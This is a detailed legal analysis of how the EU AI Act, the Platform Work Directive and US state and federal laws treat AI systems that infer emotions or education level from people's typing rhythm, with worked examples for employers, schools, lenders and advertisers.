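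A recruiter can still test how fast applicants type if the job requires it. The ban also doesn't cover guessing an applicant's education level from the same test, since education is not an emotion, but other parts of the Act may apply.

In a support chat, the customer and the employee both type. A company that wants to detect angry customers must therefore keep its own staff out of the analysis. The Commission makes some allowance for systems that unavoidably pick up a few employees, such as security staff at a stadium, as long as the system isn't aimed at them and they suffer no disadvantage. A company has less excuse with a chat program, because each keystroke comes from a known account.

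Averaging the results for a team wouldn't necessarily avoid the ban either. The Commission considers it unlawful to monitor a team's emotional tone by inferring emotions from its video calls, but it allows systems that measure the general mood of a crowd without inferring any individual's emotions. A typing tool would normally have to estimate each person's emotion before calculating an average, so it would still make the banned inference even if the manager saw only the team's score.

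The guidelines make an exception for training. An employer may use emotion recognition to help staff practise if the results are not shared with anyone responsible for personnel decisions and do not affect appraisal, promotion or the working relationship. For example, a support agent could practise difficult chats and see privately when their typing suggested frustration.

The Commission's view on training has a weak legal basis, and a court might reject it, because Article 5(1)(f) has exceptions for medical and safety reasons but none for training. An employer that relied on this view would need to do more than promise not to look at the scores. The safest design would keep them on the employee's own device and delete them after the session, because a manager who can open the scores may later use them.

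### Schools, universities and online courses

The term "education institutions" covers public and private institutions at every level, including vocational schools and online teaching, as well as admissions. According to the European Commission, national authorities normally accredit or approve these institutions, and a key feature of the institutions is that they can award certificates.

A school may not use AI to infer from typing how interested or attentive its students are. The Commission puts such inferences within the ban, even though attention is not an obvious example of an emotion and the school may only want to know who is working. The school could still see that a student had typed nothing for ten minutes, as long as it did not use software to infer that the student was bored.

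The ban also affects well-meant teaching software. A program that offers a hint when a student's typing suggests frustration is inferring an emotion, even if it doesn't report it to the teacher. Under the Commission's guidelines, a school could require students to use such a program only if the emotion inference were removed. The program could instead offer a hint after three wrong answers, which doesn't involve inferring how the student feels.

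Software that is banned at work or in education can be lawful elsewhere. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that uses emotion recognition. The ban protects a student whose school requires the app, but not someone who chooses to use it outside any institution. Unless the provider sells directly to schools, it may not know which kind of user it has. An independent online course that issues its own certificates is harder to classify, because issuing certificates is typical of an educational institution but the course may not be accredited. If an employer requires its staff to take the course, the workplace part of the ban could apply.

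The ban again exempts role-play training, so student actors and teachers may use emotion recognition to practise, provided the results can't affect their grades or qualifications.

### Medical and safety reasons

The European Commission interprets the ban's medical exception narrowly. In its view, the exception covers therapeutic uses only in medical devices with the CE mark that EU law requires, and doesn't cover general monitoring of wellbeing. The Commission specifically mentions systems that detect burnout or depression at work or in education as prohibited. A provider therefore can't make burnout detection lawful by offering it as a wellbeing service and claiming a medical purpose, even if the employer has good intentions or offers counselling to everyone the system flags.

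The text of the Act is less strict, since it refers only to "medical or safety reasons". Depression is an illness, and elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission lists detecting depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition. A company doctor who used a certified device to assess one patient would have a much better claim to the exception than an employer that screened its whole staff. No keyboard study so far would justify such screening on medical grounds. Kutcher and colleagues found that remote monitoring had not yet significantly improved outcomes even for people already diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

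Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, so a company could not rely on the safety exception to monitor employees' stress in order to find dishonest ones. The Commission accepts that an employer may measure anxiety or boredom where these create a specific danger, for example when someone works with dangerous machinery or chemicals. The employer can't use these results to assess performance.

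Few dangerous jobs consist mainly of typing, but entering commands in the control room of a chemical plant might be one. The employer would still have to show an objective need and use the system on no more people, and for no longer, than necessary. It would also have to consider less intrusive alternatives, such as shorter shifts or a second operator to confirm critical commands. Either would be better than a typing model that missed a quarter of anxious operators.

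Systems covered by the exception must still comply with the GDPR and the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Member states may also give workers more protection. The Commission gives the example of a national law that prohibits emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a provider with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. Authorities set the actual fine case by case. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a state school might face no fine for a breach that would bring a private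 school a large one.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products for compliance, are responsible for enforcing the ban. In the Netherlands the AP is one of the supervisors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the use of AI systems for emotion recognition*. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the relevant authority, even if the system didn't analyse their own typing.

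The rules on fines took effect in August 2025, six months after the ban. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

No fine or court judgment under Article 5(1)(f) seems to have attracted wide attention by early December 2026. Authorities don't always announce investigations, so some may be under way. Employees would struggle to start a case about typing because they can't see whether their employer uses a keystroke log on its server for a security check or a stress score. An authority that received a complaint would need to examine the system's documentation, outputs and training labels to find out.

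## EU rules for typing analysis that the ban does not cover

An online shop in the EU may use AI to infer from a customer's typing that they are getting frustrated. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give keystroke-based emotion recognition of customers as an example of a use that the ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not cover. The AI Act treats such a system as high-risk. Companies may sell and use it if they meet strict requirements, which won't apply until December 2027.

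The ban on inferring emotions never covers education level, which is not an emotion. How an organisation uses the result mainly determines whether a system that infers education from typing is high-risk. A duty to tell people about the analysis took effect on 2 August 2026 for both emotion and education inference.

### Emotion inference about customers and users

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics, education and employment. The list is exhaustive, and point 1(c) covers emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed explanation of the list.

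The European Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission later extended the deadline for comments to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the examples about typing could still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, as the Commission acknowledges in the general part of the draft.

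As with the ban, the European Commission counts typing rhythm, but not the content of typed text, as biometric data. A support chat that detects angry customers from their typing rhythm is therefore high-risk, while one that only looks for angry words is not high-risk on this ground. A provider can't avoid the rule by labelling the output an "angry attitude" instead of an emotion.

Showing the result only to the user doesn't stop a system from being high-risk either. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a smart watch that monitors its wearer's mood, whether or not anyone else sees the readings. By the same reasoning, a phone keyboard that tracks mood, as BiAffect does in research, would be high-risk if a company sold it to the public, even if the data never left the phone.

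Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, state its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. For typing analysis, the data requirement may be the hardest to meet. Most participants in the field studies were students, so a provider with similar data would have little evidence that its model worked for a bank's older customers. The provider would also need results from testing the model on people whose typing was not used to train it.

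### Manipulation and exploitation

Two other bans can apply to emotion inference about customers. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that distorts behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

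A shop that offers a small discount when a customer seems hesitant would not normally come close to that threshold. A gambling site might reach it if it detected distress from typing and then offered more credit to players who were losing heavily. Stress and sadness are not in themselves vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b), but depression can be a disability, and severe debt could count as an economic situation.

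Typing models perform weakly, which would make such a case harder to prove. If a system can barely tell which players are distressed, an authority will struggle to show that detecting distress changed their decisions. Internal documents about the company's aims could help, because both articles cover systems with the objective of distorting behaviour as well as those that have that effect. The authority would still have to show that significant harm was at least likely.

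### Whether education level is a biometric category

The Act also bans some kinds of biometric categorisation. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits AI that uses biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion or philosophical convictions, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* explains that the ban covers only these characteristics, which do not include education.

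Inferring education from typing will nevertheless usually count as biometric categorisation. Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to specific categories based on their biometric data. R2BN assigned typing logs to five education levels, and the European Commission mentions keystroke analysis as a possible basis for categorisation. A system that estimated education only from vocabulary or spelling would fall outside the definition, because it would analyse the text rather than how the person typed it.

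The definition excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Freshfields gives the example of an online marketplace that categorises customers' bodily features to let them preview a product on themselves. A chat app might claim this exception if it estimated users' education to adjust its explanations. The feature would be ancillary but hardly necessary, because the app would work without it and could ask users how much detail they wanted.

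Biometric categorisation is high-risk under point 1(b) of Annex III only if it infers "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". The European Commission, relying on Recital 54, takes this to mean the characteristics that Article 9(1) of the GDPR protects. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act already bans inferring many of those from biometric data, so the Commission considers ethnic origin, genetic data and health the most relevant of the rest.

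Two of the Commission's examples of systems outside point 1(b) involve typing. One uses a customer's keystrokes to infer their gender for purposes such as personalised advertising. The other estimates age from keystrokes or facial features to keep minors away from harmful content or age-restricted services. The draft has no equivalent example for education, but the same reasoning applies because Article 9(1) doesn't list gender, age or education. The law firm Hogan Lovells found few surprises in this part of the draft (*European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, 2026).

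A court could interpret "protected" more broadly, to include characteristics that discrimination law protects. That would cover gender and age, contrary to the Commission's examples, but probably not education, which the EU's equality directives don't list. The best argument for including education is that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on social origin, which is closely related to it.

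The Commission's reading also leaves out indirect inferences, because it requires the sensitive characteristic to be the system's output. In the experiment that CREST reported, typing carried information about a person's native language. A model might therefore rate people as less educated largely because they typed like non-native speakers. It would fall outside point 1(b) because its output would be education level, not ethnic origin. An employer or lender that relied on it could still breach the rules on indirect discrimination, but someone would have to notice the pattern to challenge it.

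### Hiring, education, credit and policing

A system that infers education is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, and the European Commission interprets it broadly to include systems that appreciably influence a decision without making it, for example by scoring applicants. Software that inferred applicants' education from a typed test and used it to rank them would therefore be high-risk. Software that only sorts the degrees listed on CVs into standard categories may be exempt as a preparatory tool. It would also be more reliable than inferring education from typing, given the doubts about R2BN's accuracy on unseen people.

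Point 4(a) also covers targeted job advertisements. A system that showed graduate vacancies only to visitors whose typing suggested a degree would be high-risk, although using the same guess to advertise shoes would not be. The Commission makes an exception for targeting that follows directly from objective requirements of the job. Targeting based on typing would have a weak claim to this exception, because the model might misclassify a qualified doctor, who might then never see a hospital's advertisement.

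An employer might buy a typing tool intended for marketing and use it to rank applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The employer would be responsible for the testing and documentation, probably without access to the training data.

In education, point 3 covers admissions and assessing what level of education a person should receive. It would apply to a university that used typing to help choose applicants, or to decide whether a new student belonged in a beginners' or an advanced class. The European Commission does not treat teaching software as high-risk merely because it adjusts the difficulty of exercises, but the software is normally high-risk if the results affect a student's final grade. Point 3(d) covers software that monitors students for cheating during tests, and the Commission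 names keystroke analysis as one technique such software uses.

Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes a credit score. The Commission gives level of education as an example of data such an evaluation may use. A lender whose credit model included an education level inferred from typing would therefore be using a high-risk system. In the Commission's view, point 5(b) covers ordinary loans and mortgages but not premium credit cards or travel loans. It also excludes systems that classify customers for marketing, as long as the classification is not used to assess their credit.

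Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt from point 5(b), but not necessarily from the other points. A bank that compares a customer's typing with a stored profile is checking identity, which is not high-risk. If the bank also inferred from hesitant typing that the customer was frightened or intended to commit fraud, its system could count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition includes intentions.

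Tsimperidis and colleagues suggested inferring education to help criminal investigators work out who wrote a message. Point 6(e) covers AI for profiling people in such investigations, so police who used R2BN in this way would probably be using a high-risk system. The Commission also gives an example in which software identifies the person typing a fraudulent message by matching their typing rhythm with stored profiles. It classifies this as remote biometric identification, which is high-risk under point 1(a).

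### The profiling rule

A system with a purpose on the Annex III list can still avoid high-risk status if it plays only a minor role. Under Article 6(3), the provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
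- prepare for an assessment on the Annex III list

This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and the European Commission notes that simply sorting people by age, sex or height doesn't necessarily meet it. Predicting someone's education or emotional state from their typing goes further, because it draws a new conclusion about them.

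A provider of recruitment software therefore can't use Article 6(3) to exempt an education score by presenting it as background information for a human recruiter. Putting the typing model and the ranking tool in separate programs wouldn't help either, because the Commission treats them as one system if together they materially influence a decision.

The profiling rule removes an exemption but does not add any uses to Annex III. An advertiser that infers education from typing is profiling its customers, but its system still isn't high-risk because Annex III doesn't list ordinary advertising.

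One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with this rule. A human supervisor of an online exam suspects that a student is copying from a hidden source and uses an AI system to check the student's data, which reveals unusual keystroke patterns consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt the system as a tool that improves completed human work. But checking whether a particular student is cheating seems to involve evaluating that student's behaviour, which would make it profiling. The Commission should correct or explain this example in the final version, since exam companies could rely on it.

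A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed in 2025 to abolish this registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in simplified form. Outsiders can therefore find out which providers have exempted their own products.

### The duty to inform people

Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them. Unlike point 1(b) of Annex III, this duty is not limited to sensitive characteristics. *EU AI Act Update*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary of the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, mentions a system that groups visitors by age. An advertiser that infers education from typing must therefore inform the people whose typing it analyses, even though its system isn't high-risk.

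Deployers must give the information clearly and no later than a person's first exposure to the system. For typing analysis, exposure presumably begins with the first key press that the system records. A notice shown when the customer sends the message would be too late, because the software may already have analysed the draft.

The form of the notice depends on the setting. Stephenson Harwood mentions pop-ups before a game starts, signs where cameras capture faces, and standard icons if people will recognise them. For typing, the closest equivalent would be a short notice beside the text box. A reference to "keystroke patterns or rhythms" deep in a privacy policy is unlikely to be enough. The Commission doesn't accept disclosures buried in terms and conditions for the related duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

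In *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, advises deployers to adapt the notice to the people concerned, such as children or people with disabilities. AKOS also considers that Article 50 requires deployers to explain how the system operates, but not why they use it. The GDPR does require them to state their purpose. One notice could cover both, for example by telling customers that the company analyses their typing rhythm to estimate frustration and transfer frustrated customers to a human agent.

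The duty to inform people doesn't give them a right to refuse the analysis, and it doesn't apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards. Telling people about a system doesn't make it lawful, so an employer that displays a notice is still bound by the ban on emotion inference. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

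The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, but formally adopted them later than some reports suggest. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), formal adoption would follow once all the translations were ready, and the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The page was last updated on 5 November 2026, which suggests that they were formally adopted by then but doesn't establish when. The Article 50 duty itself has applied since 2 August.

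### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published an amending regulation, 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. Parliament had backed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Cooley says the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

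Until December 2027, a company can therefore sell a system that infers customers' emotions from typing without meeting the AI Act's requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The bans in Article 5, the duty to inform people and the GDPR already apply. The Budapest Bank case showed that a data protection authority can stop emotion analysis of customers without relying on the AI Act. But data protection authorities usually act after a company has started using a system, whereas the high-risk rules require providers to test and document a system before selling it.

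Some systems may avoid the high-risk rules for much longer. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully places a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. A company could release a typing-based emotion detector in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years, but it would probably want to update the model, and a significant redesign would bring the system under the rules. Cooley gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could include admissions software for some public universities.

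### The rules for five uses

The table assumes that an AI system makes each inference from typing rhythm. "High-risk" means that the requirements apply from 2 December 2027, subject to the transitional rules. "Notice" means that the deployer must already inform people under Article 50(3). The GDPR applies in every case.

| Use | Inferring emotion | Inferring education level |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter assessing applicants | Banned, apart from medical or safety uses | High-risk; notice |
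| University selecting students | Banned, apart from medical or safety uses | High-risk; notice |
| Lender deciding on an ordinary personal loan | High-risk; notice | High-risk; notice |
| Advertiser choosing which product to show | High-risk; notice; banned if it meets the conditions for harmful manipulation or exploitation | Not high-risk; notice; the ban on exploitation could apply in extreme cases |
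| Chat app adapting its replies for private users | High-risk; notice | Not high-risk; notice |

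## Platform work rules and the law in the United States

The AI Act bans employers from inferring frustration from the rhythm of a worker's typing but, as the Commission interprets it, not from the words typed. The EU's rules on platform work ban both. No US federal statute specifically forbids inferring workers' emotions, and the state laws that mention typing rhythm mainly cover its use to identify people.

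### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers paid work that a company organises through an app or website with the help of automated monitoring or decision-making. This includes the work of couriers and drivers, who type little on the job, but also small online tasks, such as tagging data, during which a platform could record every key a worker presses.

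Article 7 prohibits a platform from using automated systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, so it may not use a stress score that another company has calculated. A separate prohibition stops the platform from processing any other personal data to infer that state, so it may not calculate a stress score itself.

Both prohibitions apply to "any personal data", so they cover typing rhythm, the wording of messages and a driver's location history. A recital lists keystrokes among "biometrics-based data", which need not identify anyone, but Article 7 doesn't use that term. The dispute over whether the AI Act's definition of biometric data requires identification therefore doesn't affect these prohibitions.

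The software doesn't have to be AI either, so a platform that labelled its workers as bored using a fixed dwell-time cutoff set by a manager would breach Article 7. This wider scope could matter. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports an OECD survey in which 67% of US firms and 4% of European ones used software to sanction workers, and most of the tools were not AI.

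Unlike the AI Act, Article 7 has no exception for medical or safety reasons. A platform also cannot rely on workers' consent, because under the recitals consent is not a valid basis for processing their data. A platform must still assess whether its automated systems put workers under psychological strain, but it can do that without inferring anyone's emotions.

The prohibitions protect everyone who does platform work in the EU, including people who are genuinely self-employed, wherever the platform is based. They apply from the start of recruitment. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million. The directive does not protect ordinary office employees, even if their employer uses the same software that a platform uses.

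Article 7's list of things a platform may not infer includes ethnic origin, migration status and disability, but not education level. A platform could therefore estimate from typing whether an applicant has a degree, but not whether the applicant is a migrant. The two estimates might be hard to separate, since typing also carries information about a person's native language. If the platform used the education estimate to hand out work, it would have to tell workers what data the system uses and how it weighs each main factor. Workers could also demand an explanation of a decision, and only a human could suspend or dismiss them.

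Under Article 7, a platform may check a worker's identity at login by comparing their typing rhythm with a sample they provided earlier, if the GDPR allows it. The platform may not search a database of many people's typing to identify someone.

Data protection authorities enforce Article 7, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for the most serious GDPR breaches.

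### Countries that met the deadline

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

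The delay affects Article 7 as well as the better-known rules on employment status. Until a country passes its own law, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Judges must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not produce a ban on reading emotions from text. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies everywhere in the EU without national legislation. A German platform that uses AI to score typing rhythm for emotion is therefore already breaking the law, while one that scores only the wording of messages may be subject only to the GDPR.

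The Commission has urged governments to complete the work "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, which could also leave some workers worse off in the meantime.

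### Proposals to protect all workers

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, for rules on algorithmic management in all workplaces (European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor and judge work. The blog talanews (2025) reports that members called for a ban on processing data about workers' emotional state, which would extend the central idea of Article 7 to ordinary employees.

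The resolution has no legal force. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI in the workplace*, reports that opponents led by the centre-right removed a call for a legislative initiative, leaving it unclear whether Parliament wanted binding rules. In its 2026 reply, the Commission did not promise legislation on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work European Commission keeps its intentions vague*.

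The next opportunity is the Quality Jobs Act, a law on working conditions that the European Commission is preparing. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas for possible action. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing by Parliament's research service, Pape (2026) cautions that the Commission may not propose new measures in all five. The Commission had still not published its proposal on 1 December, when three federations, including the construction unions' federation EFBWW, rallied in Brussels to demand a strong text. The responsible Commissioner hoped the proposal would be adopted in early December.

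Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the new law should prohibit intrusive surveillance and cover every sector and technology. They point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still put excessive pressure on staff. For typing analysis, the most useful provision would be a ban covering "any personal data", the phrase used in Article 7. A ban limited to biometric data or to AI would add little to the protection employees already have.

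### California's privacy act

The California Consumer Privacy Act includes "keystroke patterns or rhythms" in its definition of biometric information. TikTok and DeepSeek have used the same phrase in their privacy policies, and their lawyers may well have taken it from the Act. If so, the phrase may reflect cautious drafting more than a particular interest in typing.

The definition requires that biometric information be used, or intended for use, to establish someone's identity, and that keystroke patterns "contain identifying information". A bank that checks a customer's typing at login clearly meets both conditions. An employer that uses typing only to estimate frustration can argue that it doesn't meet the first, even if the recording is detailed enough to identify the worker. The worker could answer that the statute lists keystroke patterns as an example and so covers them whenever they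 contain identifying information. The employer has the better argument, because the examples illustrate a definition that begins with the purpose of establishing identity.

Winning the argument would not help the worker much, because the act gives extra protection to biometric information only when a business processes it to identify someone uniquely. A burnout estimate might qualify for the extra protection as health information, but a score for momentary frustration probably wouldn't.

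Both the keystrokes and the score are still personal information. The act expressly includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including "psychological trends". Education level inferred from typing would also count. The law therefore treats emotion and education level in much the same way. It regulates what a business must tell people about either inference and what they can do about it.

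Since January 2023, employees, job applicants and contractors have had the same rights under the act as customers. An employer must tell them what data it collects and why. They can ask the employer to show, correct or delete it, subject to exceptions, and the employer may not punish them for asking. They can also limit some uses of sensitive information and stop the employer from selling their data, but they have no general right to refuse monitoring. The act applies mainly to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or with data on very large numbers of people.

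An employer's use of data must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Probably the best argument against frustration scoring in California, as under the GDPR, is that it fails this test because typing models perform poorly on new people. But workers can't sue under the act on that ground, because it allows private lawsuits only over data breaches. The state's privacy agency or attorney general would have to bring the case.

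### California's rules on automated decisions

The privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. These duties apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision, such as hiring, dismissal, pay or the allocation of work. The business must explain the system before using it, give people access to information about how the system reached a decision, and in some cases let them opt out.

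These duties still apply to a system with a human reviewer unless that person understands the output, considers it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. For example, the duties apply if software automatically gives the best shifts to the staff it scores as least frustrated, but not if a supervisor looks at the scores, talks to the staff and then decides.

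An employer can refuse to let workers opt out of automated work allocation if it uses the system only for that purpose and the system works as intended without unlawful discrimination. Given the published studies of typing, an employer would find it hard to show that a frustration detector works.

The regulations separately require a risk assessment when a business systematically observes workers or students and uses automation to infer things like their ability, performance, behaviour or mental health. This probably covers both a frustration score and an estimate of education level. A business also needs an assessment if it intends to use personal information to train emotion-recognition technology. It must complete the assessment before starting any new use, and by the end of 2027 for uses already under way before 2026. The employer must write down its reasons in the assessment, but the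 requirement doesn't ban the system.

### Illinois and Washington

Illinois has the best-known biometric law in the United States, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It defines biometric identifiers as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, a closed list that doesn't include keystrokes. The act also covers information derived from those identifiers when a company uses it to identify someone, but typing rhythm isn't derived from any of them.

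Because of this omission, a company that infers employees' frustration from their typing faces no claim under the act, while one that infers it by scanning their faces may need their written release first. If a release is required and the company doesn't get one, employees can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the breach was intentional or reckless. Even where the act applies, an employer can require employees to sign the release as a condition of employment, which is the kind of consent that the Platform Work Directive rejects.

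The Illinois Human Rights Act may also help a little. Since 1 January 2026 it has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline, and it forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. An employer could breach it by using a typing model that gives disabled employees worse scores, but not by using one that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

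Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, counts keystroke patterns that contain identifying information as biometric data, and biometric data as health data. It also covers health information that a company infers from data unrelated to health. A shopping site that estimated customers' depression from their typing would therefore need their consent, unless the estimate was necessary for something they had asked for. Customers can sue under the state's consumer protection law if they can show an injury to their business or property.

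But the act excludes people "acting in an employment context". Washington's law thus protects customers but not workers, the reverse of the AI Act's ban. Washington's lawmakers, unlike the EU's, were trying to stop companies from collecting and trading health data, especially about reproductive care, after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

### State bills on inferring workers' emotions

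The closest American counterpart to Article 7 was California's AB 1221, a 2025 bill on workplace surveillance. It would have barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional or psychological state and from using tools that incorporated emotion recognition. The bill stalled in the Assembly that year.

Another Californian bill, SB 7, got much further. Both houses passed the bill, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2025. It would mainly have required employers to give notice of automated decision systems and to have a human review discipline and dismissals. It would have restricted how employers used a frustration score more than the scoring itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would burden even businesses that used harmless tools. SB 7's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor,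 SB 947, in 2026.

In Massachusetts, the proposed FAIR Act of 2025 would bar electronic monitoring that uses facial, gait or emotion recognition. Anyone planning to monitor staff in either state should check the status of SB 947 and the FAIR Act before relying on the current statutes.

Illinois enacted a law in August 2025 that bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. The law doesn't mention employers, so it doesn't protect the same person's typing at work.

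Some states require employers to give notice of monitoring. New York employers must tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, internet use or telephone calls, and get a signed or electronic acknowledgement. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. A general notice of monitoring can satisfy these laws without revealing that anyone scores workers' moods from their typing.

Unions can negotiate stricter limits. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), published by Equitable Growth, is based on a survey of unionised workers about contract provisions on these tools. Most American workers don't have a union contract, so they would have to organise before they could negotiate such limits.

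### Federal law

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Several older statutes cover parts of the problem, but an employer can usually design a typing tool to avoid them.

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting electronic communications without the consent of at least one party, which employers commonly obtain through their computer policies. The Act may not cover keyloggers at all. In 2004 a federal court in California dismissed a wiretapping charge against a man who had attached a recording device between a colleague's keyboard and computer. The court reasoned that the signals in the cable were not communications protected by the Act.

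The Americans with Disabilities Act allows medical examinations of employees only if they are job-related and necessary for the business. A typing test designed to detect depression could count as one. A score for everyday frustration probably wouldn't, because frustration isn't an illness.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which it defines to include voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge someone's honesty. A tool that looked for stress in typing to find dishonest employees, the use Lau had in mind, might be illegal, although courts would have to decide whether keystroke software is similar enough to the listed devices. The Act would not cover the same tool if the employer used it only to see who was frustrated.

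The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 2023 policy statement on biometric information includes typing patterns as an example and warns companies about inaccurate technology and secret collection. The statement describes how the Commission views existing law and creates no new ban.

For education level, discrimination law is more relevant than privacy law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't require a high-school diploma if the requirement disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no proven connection to the job. An employer that rejected people because a typing model guessed they had no degree would face the same objection. Its position would be weaker than Duke Power's because it couldn't be sure which applicants had a degree.

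A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the state rules described here apply unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### One frustration score under each law

Suppose a company pays people to answer customers' questions by chat from home. An AI model measures each worker's dwell and flight times, calculates a frustration score every hour and sends it to a supervisor, who uses it when deciding who gets the better-paid evening shifts. Every worker has received a notice and clicked "I agree".

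If the worker is an employee in Italy, the AI Act forbids the score, even with the notice and consent. If the same person works through a platform, Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive also forbids it, since Italy has transposed the directive. In Germany, the AI Act's ban still protects the platform worker because it covers contractors.

In California the company may calculate the score if the notice is accurate, the scoring is proportionate and it has assessed the risks. The worker can ask to see the results. From January 2027, the rules on automated decisions would add duties if the supervisor merely approved whatever the software recommended.

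In Illinois, the biometric act doesn't apply because it doesn't list keystrokes, but the employer must disclose its use of AI in employment decisions. In Washington, the health data act doesn't apply because the person is at work. Federal law doesn't prohibit the score in any of the three states, as long as the company doesn't use it to diagnose illness, judge honesty or discriminate.

Small changes to the system can reverse the outcome in the EU, but matter less in California:

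| What the company does | AI Act | Platform Work Directive | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers frustration from typing rhythm with AI | Banned | Banned | Allowed with notice and risk assessment |
| Infers frustration only from the words, with AI | Not banned, on the Commission's reading | Banned | Allowed with notice and probably a risk assessment |
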